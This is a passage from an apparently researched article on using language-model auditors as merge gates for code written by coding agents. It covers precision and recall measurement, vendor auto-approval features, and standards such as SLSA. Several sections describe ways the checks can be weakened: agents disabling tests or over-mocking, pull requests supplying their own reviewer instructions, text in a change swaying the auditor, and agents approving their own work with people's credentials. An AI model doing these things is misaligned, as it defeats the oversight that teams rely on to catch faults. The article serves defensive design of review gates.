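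Faults are also hard for reviewers to catch when the evidence is spread over time. *From Static to Dynamic* reports that existing tools still perform poorly when the evidence for a defect changes as the discussion and the code develop. A team could therefore audit the combined diff of a stack of changes before the last merge, and audit sensitive parts of the main branch at regular intervals.

### Changes that weaken the checks

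A change with no faulty application code can still do harm by disabling a check, because later faulty changes can then pass. If an agent sets the test stage to `continue-on-error`, for example, the tests still run but a failure no longer stops the pipeline. A new invoice page could then fail the ownership test and still reach the gate with a successful build.

Salesforce has a reviewer for this, called "enforcement-bypass". Cazalet says that it looks for four kinds of change in particular:

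- turning off strict mode in TypeScript, which makes the compiler check more of the code
- disabling a security rule in a linter
- allowing a test stage to fail
- adding source files to the list that a static analysis tool skips

In 30 days, enforcement-bypass ran on more than 2,200 pull requests and reported 369 findings. Developers rejected three of them as inaccurate, or 0.8%. This rate is promising, and is perhaps so low because the task is narrow and the evidence is usually a visible line in a settings file. But a developer who ignores a finding hasn't rejected it, so the true share of false alarms could be higher. Salesforce also doesn't report how many weakened checks the reviewer missed, or how many of the 369 the developers reversed.

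Some of these changes are legitimate. A team may need to disable a broken test for a day to release an urgent fix. The author should then give a reason and an end date, and the gate can block merges if the test is still off after that date.

Tests can also become weaker without any change to a setting. One way is through mocks, which replace real components, such as a database, during a test. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents added proportionally more mocks than other contributors to the same repositories, 36% against 28%. Mocks are often useful because they make tests fast. But if the invoice test uses a mock database that returns an invoice to anyone, it will pass whether or not the library restricts queries. A coverage threshold, which GitHub offers as a merge rule, won't reveal this because the test still runs the page's code.

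People often don't look at the files where an agent could weaken a check. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studied agents' pull requests that changed both a program and the infrastructure that deploys it. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of them merged without human inspection. Among outside contributors with no special privileges, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower if the contributor was an agent. Many of these changes probably had nothing to do with tests or scanners, so the figures don't show how often agents weaken a check, but they suggest that a team can't assume somebody will notice when it happens.

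### Protecting the gate's own settings

The gate also depends on its settings, including its pipeline files, the auditor's instructions, the list of skipped files and the severity that blocks a merge. If these come from the branch under review, a change can alter the rules that apply to it. A reviewer like enforcement-bypass can't fully prevent this, because a change that removes it from the pipeline may stop it from running.

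Requiring a check by name isn't enough, because the rule doesn't control what the check runs. At the startup in *Who Approved This?*, the main branch accepted only changes that had one approval and had passed a check called `test`. The team later split that job into several parallel ones and gave the old name to a final job that waits for them all. This was a sensible improvement, but an edit that emptied the job would also have kept the name and met the requirement.

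The auditor's instructions may be just as exposed. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) changed Copilot's reviewer to read its instructions from the branch under review instead of the branch it will merge into. Teams can now test new instructions before merging them, but a pull request can also supply the instructions for its own review.

This matters more if Copilot's approval counts towards a merge. GitHub lets administrators choose which file paths Copilot may approve. Teams should leave out the pipeline files, the reviewer's instructions and the settings of linters and scanners, and require a named person to approve changes to them. The list of files to hide from Copilot is in the repository's settings, where a pull request can't edit it (GitHub, 2026).

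Cloudflare's teams turn on the reviewer with a few lines in their own pipeline file and can put project-specific review instructions in a file called AGENTS.md. Cloudflare doesn't say what happens if a merge request deletes the lines that turn on the reviewer. A team copying the design could define the required job in a separate repository that coding agents can't write to.

Text inside a change can also influence the auditor that reads it, so the gate's software should keep untrusted text separate from the auditor's instructions.

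For most settings, the safest rule is to apply a change to the gate only after it has merged. Authors then can't test a new setting on the pull request that introduces it, an inconvenience GitHub wanted to remove. To allow such testing, a team can audit the pull request twice, once with the old settings and once with the new ones, and use only the result from the old settings to decide whether to merge.

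## What evidence should an auditor need before it may block merges?

An auditor should have to meet a higher standard to block a merge than to leave a comment, because a wrong comment wastes a few minutes of a developer's time, while a wrong block can hold up a release. Salesforce has published its standard for Golden Gate, whose "skills" each check for one risk and have to qualify separately. A reliable check for exposed passwords, for example, could block merges even if the architecture check were still unreliable.

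### How Salesforce promotes a check

Cazalet describes roughly these stages:

1. Salesforce runs the skill on fixtures, which are small prepared examples with known answers.
2. It runs the skill on samples of vulnerable code, which the skill should flag, and of clean code, which the skill should leave alone.
3. It runs the skill on open-source projects and backtests it on a large collection of the company's own merged pull requests. Only findings that recur in most runs count as evidence.
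4. The skill starts work in advisory mode, where developers see its findings and can dispute them.
5. The skill may block merges after tests on at least five repositories and an independent audit of a sample of its findings, provided that the recurring findings reach 95% precision.

A skill that recognises a textbook attack in a fixture may still misjudge ordinary changes, which is why the backtests matter. One skill, "change-impact-review", had a precision of 45% across 75 pull requests. It kept flagging routine maintenance and everyday bugs as risks to the whole system. Salesforce held the skill in draft, so no developer saw its comments. Some of those bugs were presumably real, but the skill overstated how much of the system they affected, and a gate that blocks on severity would have wrongly refused those changes.

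The 95% is hard to interpret because Cazalet doesn't say how many findings were in the audited sample. If 19 of 20 findings are correct, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. If 190 of 200 are correct, it is probably at least 91%. A team that copies the rule should specify the sample size as well as the percentage.

A backtest on merged pull requests may underestimate the auditor's precision, because those changes have already been through review and contain fewer faults than the changes that reach a gate. A backtest on samples of vulnerable code may overestimate it, because faults are more common there.

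Salesforce publishes no minimum recall. A skill could reach 95% precision by reporting only the most obvious tenth of the faults it is meant to find. The omission is defensible when deciding whether a skill may block merges, because such a skill rarely stops a sound change. It becomes dangerous if the team starts to treat the absence of reported faults as evidence that a change is safe.

A skill may also behave differently in daily use than it did during qualification, so developers and repository owners can bypass it or roll it back quickly. Cazalet advises designing the rollback process before releasing the skill.

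### What the field figures measure

Over 30 days, Golden Gate's skills ran about 77,000 times on more than 14,000 pull requests, and developers rejected under 0.5% of the findings as false alarms. Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings from its own Code Review as incorrect. Each company measured its own tool. The figures suggest that few findings annoyed developers enough for them to object, but they don't establish that the remaining findings were correct.

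According to Anthropic's manual, every comment comes with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and the thumbs-down means "wrong or noisy". Clicking is optional and doesn't affect the pull request, so a developer who thinks a comment is wrong can ignore it. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 1% figure comes from these buttons.

Suppose a reviewer reports 1,000 findings, 200 of them wrong, and developers mark only eight of the wrong ones as incorrect. The share marked incorrect is 0.8%, but 20% of the findings are wrong, so the precision is 80%.

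Developers may neither accept nor reject many of an auditor's comments. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of reactions to their reviewer's comments were positive, but that developers changed the code after only 52.7% of its comments. The other 47.3% may include false alarms, correct but unimportant points, and comments that nobody read. Salesforce's standard allows 5% of findings to be wrong, but developers reject under 0.5% of findings. Either the live skills are far more accurate than the standard requires, or developers reject fewer than one in ten of the wrong findings.

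Developers have several reasons to stay silent. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some reported that AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify. There may often be no human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found that 58.77% of those reviewed had only agent reviewers, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record.

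Authors can also abandon a change without disputing any comments. Among the 3,109 pull requests in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), authors abandoned 34.88% of those reviewed only by agents, compared with 21.60% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the difference to noisy comments. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that silent authors are satisfied. *Missing data as data* illustrates the general problem with a survey about burglaries, where an absence of reports is much more informative if 99% of a city has answered than if 10% has.

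Developers' responses to a review comment are an imperfect guide to whether it was correct. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) notes that industrial studies of model reviewers generally rely on these responses. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), when developers did not adopt an agent's comment, the most common reason was that the design was intentional. Less often, the comment was incorrect.

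A change to the line a reviewer commented on is weak evidence that the problem was fixed. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that wrongly accepts negative quantities. If somebody reformats the code, the hosting platform marks the review comment as outdated, but the bug remains. In Alenezi's test on small constructed programs, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. The same mistake could easily happen in real projects, though not at that rate.

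Like Cloudflare's override rate, Salesforce's and Anthropic's figures exclude missed faults, because a missed fault produces no finding for anyone to reject. This omission matters because incompleteness was the most frequent problem developers had with AI review in the *Level Up!* survey, and 54% of respondents encountered it at least half the time.

### Finding the faults an auditor missed

To measure false acceptance, a team needs faulty changes that it identified without relying on the auditor. It can find some in its own history by looking for changes that it later reverted or that caused incidents. For each one, the team restores the repository to its state at the time and runs the auditor on the change.

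Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tested OpenAI's Codex on code changes that had contributed to past incidents. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), engineers judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than 10 incidents, about 22% of those examined, which was the best result of any tool Datadog tried. Codex's review would not have helped with the rest, but human reviewers had already passed all of these changes, so the faults were probably harder to find than most. The 22% figure may also be too high, because engineers who know what went wrong can see a warning in a vague comment that they would have skimmed at the time.

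Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did the same on a larger scale in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 reviews from 98 open-source projects and 800 from one company's private repositories. They deleted the later history, restricted internet access and didn't tell the reviewer that a bug existed. On the open-source projects, Claude Opus 5's five top-ranked findings included 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people had found afterwards. The models did much worse on the private repositories, with drops of up to 25.5%.

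These figures give the share of bugs found and don't include verdicts. A gate would still let a bug through if the reviewer found it but called it minor, so a replay for a merge gate should record both the verdict and whether the auditor named the actual fault.

Replays depend on tracing each fault to the change that caused it, and this tracing can pick the wrong change. CRBugBench finds the change that last edited the lines a later fix repaired, but that change may have been a harmless tidy-up. It used a model to filter out such mistakes, and 37 of the 40 bugs checked by hand were valid. Reverts are also ambiguous, since a team may undo a sound change because a customer disliked it. A history of known faults also leaves out those that nobody has noticed, which the auditor may be especially likely to miss.

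Some tests avoid the tracing problem by undoing a later fix. The resulting diff tends to be small and centred on the fault, whereas the original change may have buried the fault among hundreds of other lines. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* that most security benchmarks work this way. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, instead uses 265 tasks built from the original changes that introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight frontier models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of these vulnerabilities.

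A team can also plant faults by copying a recent sound change, deleting the ownership check or reversing a condition, and submitting the result to the auditor in a disposable repository. This provides as many examples as the team needs, with known answers. But people tend to plant faults that are easy to think of. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), for example, used valid code with a wrong variable, expression or function call. Mahmud's reviewers missed real mistakes about three times as often as artificial ones. The team would get more realistic faults by giving its own coding agent tasks with hidden tests and keeping the attempts that fail.

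The planted change should also have a plausible description. In one CRBugBench task from Selenium, a browser automation tool, every model the researchers examined accepted a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both a code comment and the pull request. Coding agents routinely write such descriptions, so a test without them would probably be too easy.

Neither method covers unknown kinds of fault, so people should also review a random sample of the changes that the auditor passed. The reviewers shouldn't know the auditor's verdict, and they need more time than an ordinary review allows. In the projects behind CRBugBench, people found about as many bugs after merging as before, which suggests that ordinary human review misses many bugs.

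This sample shows what share of the passed changes are faulty, which can be far lower than the false acceptance rate. In a made-up month, a gate receives 1,000 changes:

```
passed:   900, of which people read 100 and find 3 faulty    about 27 faulty in all
refused:  100, of which people confirm that 40 are faulty    40 faulty

false acceptance rate = 27 / (27 + 40) ≈ 40%
```

The auditor let through 40% of the faulty changes, even though only 3% of the changes it passed are faulty. The 40% figure is very rough because it depends on just three faults in a sample of 100. The true share of faulty changes among those passed could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, which corresponds to a false acceptance rate between 12% and 66%.

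OpenHands uses a cheaper method that doesn't close this gap. It has a model list the suggestions made by its review bot and by people, then calculates precision and recall from the suggestions that reached the merged code. A fault that neither the bot nor a person raised therefore doesn't lower the bot's recall.

### How many faults to test

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, warns that finding no side effects in a trial doesn't prove a drug safe. Readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. Likewise, an auditor that catches every planted fault may still be unreliable, depending on how thorough the test was and how many faults it included.

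Suppose the auditor's true false acceptance rate is *p* and the team tests it on *n* independent faults. The chance that it catches all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3 / n

n = 30:    p ≈ 10%
n = 300:   p ≈ 1%
```

If the auditor accepts none of 300 planted faults, the team can claim a false acceptance rate below about 1%. With only 30 planted faults, that limit rises to about 10%. The table gives the upper limits for cases where the auditor accepts some faults.

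| Faults tested | None passed | One passed | Three passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

These limits hold only if the planted faults represent the ones that reach the gate. If all 300 are missing ownership checks, the result applies only to missing ownership checks. If they are 300 variations on ten basic mistakes, the test is closer to one with ten faults. Running the auditor ten times on the same 30 faults shows how much its verdicts vary, but still tests only 30 faults. If the team rewrites the prompt to catch a fault the auditor missed, it needs new faults to test the new prompt.

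The same arithmetic applies to the sample of passed changes, but it limits the share of passed changes that are faulty, not the false acceptance rate. If people read 300 passed changes and find no fault, that share is probably below about 1%. In the made-up month above, the auditor could still have passed nine faulty changes and refused 40, a false acceptance rate of 18%.

Few teams will need 1,000 faults at first. Several reviewers accepted 40% or more of the failed patches in the tests on real projects described earlier, and a small test can reveal a rate that high. If an auditor passes 40 of 100 faults, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The team then knows it can't rely on a PASS and would learn little from testing another 200 faults.

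### Choosing a threshold when the errors cost different amounts

The same test can compare several settings of the gate. The next table uses invented results for 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty. Blocking a sound change wastes one hour. A missed fault wastes two hours in the low-loss case, perhaps because it affects only an internal tool, and 20 hours in the high-loss case.

| What blocks a merge | Faulty changes passed | Sound changes blocked | Total cost, cheap faults | Total cost, expensive faults |
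|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any warning or critical finding | 5 | 95 | 105 hours | 195 hours |
| Critical findings only | 15 | 19 | 49 hours | 319 hours |
| Critical findings with a failing test attached | 30 | 4 | 64 hours | 604 hours |

The middle setting is best for the internal tool. The strictest setting catches 10 more faulty changes than the middle one but also blocks 76 more sound ones, so it is best where a missed fault would lose the team more than 7.6 hours. The team should estimate the time lost to missed faults and blocked sound changes before it sees the results, or it may choose estimates that justify the setting it already prefers. It should then test the chosen setting on fresh changes, because the best of several results is usually partly due to luck.

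Trębacz and colleagues apply similar reasoning to single findings. A reviewer should report a finding only if the expected saving is greater than the cost of checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm:

```
P(correct) × saving  >  cost of checking + P(incorrect) × harm of a false alarm

so   P(correct)  >  (checking + harm) / (saving + harm)
```

Suppose a finding takes half an hour to check and would save 10 hours if correct. If the auditor posts it as a comment, a false alarm does another half hour of harm, so the finding is worth reporting if it is at least 10% likely to be correct. If it blocks the merge instead, and a false alarm does four hours of harm, the threshold rises to 32%. The threshold for blocking falls to about 4% for a missing ownership check that would take 100 hours to fix after the merge.

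By this reasoning, Salesforce's 95% threshold looks very strict. Ignoring the resources spent on checking, the threshold makes sense only if a wrong block does 19 times as much harm as a correct one prevents. But the harm includes lost trust, which Cazalet calls "the real currency of any governance system", and developers who have learned to ignore one skill may ignore the others too. Trębacz and colleagues also accepted somewhat lower recall to keep developers' trust.

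A single threshold for every kind of finding still seems wasteful. A team could require 95% precision before a complaint about speed may block a merge, and much less for a finding that customers can read one another's data. It should estimate the precision for each kind of finding from audited samples. It also needs to add up the false rejections from all of its checks. If ten checks each block a different 0.5% of sound changes, together they block 5%.

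### When to measure again

A qualification applies only to the configuration the team tested. A new model can be better overall and still miss bugs that the old one caught. Yang, He and colleagues found one such improvement that came with 8.9% regressions, although Claude Opus 5 regressed on at most 1.2%. An automatic switch to an older model during an outage, like Cloudflare's, also changes the model, so the fallback should pass the same tests before its verdicts can block merges.

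Prompts need retesting for the same reason, and a prompt that helps one model may not help the next. In CRBugBench, Claude Opus 4.8 caught about 6 percentage points more bugs in its top five findings when asked for more comprehensive reviews. With the same change, Opus 5 caught almost the same share of pre-merge bugs and slightly fewer post-merge ones. Jin and Chen's stricter prompts mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other, so the team has to repeat the tests on both faulty and sound changes.

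The software and tools around the model can matter as much as the model itself. On SecPRBench, OpenAI's security-review software lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it left findings unreported, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points. A team should therefore retest the auditor after changing which files it can open or which commands it can run.

Even if the auditor stays the same, it can become less accurate because the code it reviews has changed. This might happen when the team adopts a new programming language, connects the gate to an older repository or upgrades its coding agent. Larger diffs alone could make it less accurate, since the reviewers in CRBugBench caught fewer bugs in them. Those reviewers also caught fewer bugs in pull requests that fixed other bugs.

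After any of these changes, the safest course is to return the affected check to advisory mode until it passes again. The previous version, if still available, can keep blocking merges in the meantime. Between full tests, the team could run about 30 fixed examples every week, which is too few to prove a low error rate but enough to notice a drop from 28 caught to 15.

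## Should a model's PASS be enough to merge without a person?

If an auditor's PASS can merge a change without a person's approval, the auditor needs a low false acceptance rate, which a precision standard like Salesforce's doesn't measure. At the error rates calculated earlier for GPT-5.5 on project patches, a PASS lowers the chance that a change is faulty only from 10% to about 6%.

Teams and vendors take four main approaches. Some let the model comment but require a person to approve every change. Others let the model approve changes but still expect people to review them. Several vendors treat the model's approval as enough for low-risk changes. The strictest approach lets only deterministic checks release a change and uses the model as an adviser.

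### A person approves every change

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it said that approving a pull request was "still a human call". According to Anthropic's current manual, the reviewer's findings still neither approve nor block a change.

The main argument for this rule is separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to make a change and release it alone. Anthropic warns that requiring one approval doesn't ensure this, because GitHub can count a bot's approval. Its course tells teams to require approval from code owners, who are responsible for particular files, and to make sure every file has an owner and every owner is a person. Teams should also keep the owners' credentials away from agents, since an agent with them could approve its own work under a person's name.

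The rule's weakness is that people may approve changes they have barely read. In its launch post for Code Review, Anthropic reports that its code output per engineer grew 200% in a year, and that customers say many pull requests get only a skim. Since Anthropic adopted Code Review, the share of its pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. But that figure doesn't separate the model's comments from people's, so it doesn't show that people read more closely.

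Careful reviewers make mistakes too. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, and labelling the code as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions.

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk et al., 2026) asked 17 developers what makes large generated changes hard to review. Of the 17 votes they cast for problems they considered dangerous, 12 went to problems of trust. One is that a model presents the risky and safe parts of a change with the same confidence, so a reviewer can't tell where to look.

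Even when branch protection requires a person's approval, that person can click "Approve" without reading the change. Requiring a person to approve every spelling correction may even make merging less safe, because it uses up attention that reviewers need for dangerous changes.

### The model approves, but people still review

Cloudflare's AI reviewer approves clean changes, although the company says it doesn't replace human review. It speeds up first reviews, usually finishing within minutes. Before Cloudflare built it, the median wait for a first review across the company's internal projects was often hours.

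How much this arrangement protects a team depends on whether the model's approval counts as one of those required to merge. If a project requires one approval and accepts the model's, human review is optional in practice. If it also requires a person's approval, the author still has to wait for that person. Cloudflare doesn't say which rule its projects use.

Human review can easily decline without a rule requiring it. At the company He and colleagues studied, it declined while AI review spread, though the study doesn't show that one caused the other. CodeRabbit, whose reviewer can also approve changes, tells teams that need human review to enforce it in their branch rules.

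An approval from the model could also make the next person who reads the change less careful. That person would probably benefit more from seeing what the model couldn't check, such as whether every program that uses a changed API still works.

### The model approves low-risk changes

The argument for merging without a person is that people should spend their limited attention where it matters. cubic's *Auto-approval*, the manual for its AI reviewer, gives documentation updates, test-only changes and small configuration edits as examples of changes that may not need a person. Other vendors offer similar features, including Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs*, Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, Qodo's *Auto-approval* and a policy agent from CodeAnt.

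| Tool | What the model may approve | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| cubic | Low-risk changes in which it found no issues | Product logic, infrastructure, security and data models |
| Greptile | Low-risk changes with a review score of 5 out of 5 | Changes above the team's risk cap |
| Cursor | Changes within a risk limit that meet the team's written policies | Changes in which another Cursor reviewer found a problem that needs a person |
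| CodeAnt | Changes within a risk limit, if the model is at least 80% confident | Changes to more than 300 files, or any change it can't see in full |
| Qodo | Changes that it estimates need little effort to review, if the team chooses that criterion | Changes that don't meet the team's criteria |

The vendors are fairly cautious about these features. Cursor says its agent "does not replace a full code review", Greptile recommends automatic approval only for low-risk changes, and Qodo says the repository's owner must deliberately choose to turn it on.

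The tool could classify a harmful change as low-risk. Qodo's criterion measures review effort, but a diff that deletes the invoice page's ownership check takes only seconds to read. cubic's examples include test-only changes and small configuration edits, but a coding agent could use the first to remove the ownership test and the second to stop a failed test from blocking a merge. CodeAnt's 80% threshold is reliable only if the model estimates its own confidence accurately, and some models in Mahmud's test gave estimates that were far too high.

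A missing review can also lead to an approval. Cursor's agent waits about eight minutes for the company's other reviewers and doesn't approve if one of them is still running. But if a reviewer skipped the newest commit or never started, the agent decides without that reviewer's findings. This could happen routinely if a team sets Bugbot to review each pull request only once, because Bugbot then ignores later commits.

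The same model often judges both how risky a change is and whether it is correct, so one misleading description can make both judgements wrong. In the small experiment described earlier, the model that approved the router change as a typo fix made this kind of mistake.

Some of the tools limit these risks. Cursor doesn't let a pull request loosen the policy that applies to it, and CodeAnt leaves a change unapproved if its model fails. Cubic and CodeAnt offer a shadow mode, in which the tool makes a decision but doesn't submit an approval. A team can use this mode to collect the changes that would have merged on the model's approval alone and check a sample for faults. Counting how often people agreed with the model isn't enough, because they may have only skimmed the changes.

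### Only deterministic checks release a change

Fixed rules are attractive mainly because a persuasive description of a change can't alter their result. *Auto approvals*, from the WordPress hosting service WordPress VIP, describes a bot that approves a pull request if every change either leaves the PHP code's behaviour the same, such as an added comment, or affects only certain file types, such as images and stylesheets. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* describes a related approach, in which security scanner results determine when a change needs approval.

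But a fixed rule can't check whether a change does what somebody intended. The original invoice page passed its build, tests and scan even though it exposed every customer's invoices. Fixed rules can also misclassify changes. WordPress VIP's bot classifies changes by file extension, and its approved list includes `.json` and `.css`. A JSON file can contain settings that change how a program behaves, and a stylesheet can hide a button that customers need.

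If a team automatically releases only changes that a rule can prove harmless, most changes will still wait for a person, which some teams will accept. The model is still useful as an adviser, because it can send a person changes that the rules would have released. Giving it only this power is fairly safe, since a mistaken referral takes a few minutes of someone's time.

### What reviewers say they want

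In a survey published in October 2026, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

| What respondents reported | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| They approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
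| They approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They would block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership would make them stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| They want the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| They want a named maintenance owner | 13.8% | 12.6% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests when an AI wrote the change (65% against 52%), but less likely to treat tests as sufficient reason to approve it. They seem to use tests to investigate a change and then want to understand the code themselves, and neither a passing pipeline nor a model's PASS gives them that understanding.

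The last two rows call for somebody who accepts responsibility for the change and can explain it, not just a name on the pull request. A gate can require the submitter to confirm both, but ticking a box is easy. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the submitter should also say which claims they checked personally, what evidence supports those claims and which questions are still open.

These are stated views, and people may behave differently under pressure. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, most of the reviewed agent-written pull requests had only agent reviewers, so strict human scrutiny may not be the norm. The survey's sample also doesn't represent all developers, and a question about what makes AI-authored changes harder to approve may have encouraged complaints. The survey's questions were about AI as an author, so the answers don't show how much respondents would trust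 an AI reviewer's verdict.

Accountability is still a good reason to involve a person somewhere. When a gate merges a change on a model's PASS, the people who can answer for it are the submitter and whoever wrote the approval policy, so the record should name both. It may be reasonable to take responsibility for a whole class of changes in advance, but whoever does so needs the authority to narrow the policy when it lets a fault through.

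### What the standards require

SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering as it is written and distributed, has the clearest rule, in *Source*. Level 4, its highest level for source code, requires changes to protected branches to be "agreed to by two or more trusted persons". SLSA defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization" to propose and approve changes, so a model can't be one of the two.

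SLSA accepts either an uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers, if both are trusted persons. It doesn't discuss who counts as the uploader when a coding agent opens a pull request from its own account, but the natural reading is that the agent doesn't count, so two people have to review the change. A platform's ordinary settings may not ensure this. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* says that authors can't approve their own pull requests, but if the agent's account is the author, the developer who requested the change may be able to give the only required approval.

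SLSA also lets an organisation give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception, for example to merge a change that two people haven't reviewed. The robot must work in explicitly defined contexts, and it must be impossible for one person alone to influence its identity or codebase. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates libraries, and bots that move code between repositories. Counting an LLM auditor as a trusted robot seems strained, because whoever writes a change can influence the auditor's verdict through the text of the change. A team could still argue that the auditor qualifies, since SLSA restricts influence over the robot's code and not over its verdicts.

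Level 3 doesn't require code review. A team could therefore use an LLM audit as one of its own technical controls at that level, if it documents what the control means and enforces it continuously.

PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, is more flexible. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces a requirement from version 4.0.1 that applies only when people review code before release. Those reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" and know about secure coding, and management must also review and approve the change. WithPCI's page on the parent requirement says that code reviews may be manual, automated or both.

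An LLM audit could plausibly count as an automated review, in which case the conditions for manual review wouldn't apply. The requirement doesn't mention language models, so a team should check this interpretation with its assessor. It is also unclear whether a developer who prompted an agent is the "originating code author". The safe course is to assume so and have somebody else review the change.

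Version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, from the US standards institute NIST, also lets an organisation choose review by people, analysis by tools, or both. So of these three standards, only SLSA's Level 4 clearly rules out a model as the second party.

### A text fix and a database migration

Suppose a coding agent submits two one-line changes. One fixes the typo in "Download you invoice" on the invoice page. The other is a database migration that deletes a column of old invoice numbers, which the agent classified as unused. Both pass their tests, and the auditor returns PASS for both.

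If the text fix is wrong, a developer can restore the page in minutes by reverting it. Reverting the migration restores the script but not the deleted numbers. The team would have to recover them from a backup, if it has one, and match them with invoices created since. The auditor can search the repository for the column's name, but it can't check whether the accounting team's reports, which are in another repository, still depend on the column.

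A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a person notices half of the faults that the auditor missed:

```
expected saving = chance of a fault after a PASS × chance the person notices it × harm

text fix:    1% × 50% × 0.25 hours   ≈ 5 seconds
migration:   6% × 50% × 200 hours    = 6 hours
```

Reviewing the migration would be worth an hour, whereas even five minutes would be too long for the text fix. The hour would just break even if only 1% of the migrations the auditor passed were faulty.

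The number of changed lines doesn't distinguish the two. Cloudflare's size rule would give both the lightest review unless the file's path looked related to security. Its exemption for migrations keeps them in the diff but doesn't give them a heavier review. A sample review policy from Anthropic instead bases severity on consequences, with the top level reserved for problems such as code that blocks a rollback or a migration that isn't backward compatible.

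How many people a change reaches matters, as well as whether it can be undone. The same spelling correction can't be undone in an email that has already gone to every customer, and a wrong digit in the payment instructions could send money to a stranger's account, so a team shouldn't treat all text as low-risk. A team can make a migration safer by splitting it into steps. The agent could first rename the column, so that any program still using it fails while the data is intact, and delete it a month later. The rename could still cause an outage, but the team can reverse it quickly.

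A PASS can therefore be enough for a narrow class of changes. A person should define that class in advance by listing files where a revert undoes any damage and a mistake would affect few people or do them little harm. Fixed code should check each change against the list, and the tests must pass too. The auditor may send a change to a listed file to a person, but it shouldn't be able to add files to the list. Under this rule, the text fix merges if the page's wording is in a listed file. The migration goes to the person responsible for the database, with the claim that no other program reads the column marked as unverified.
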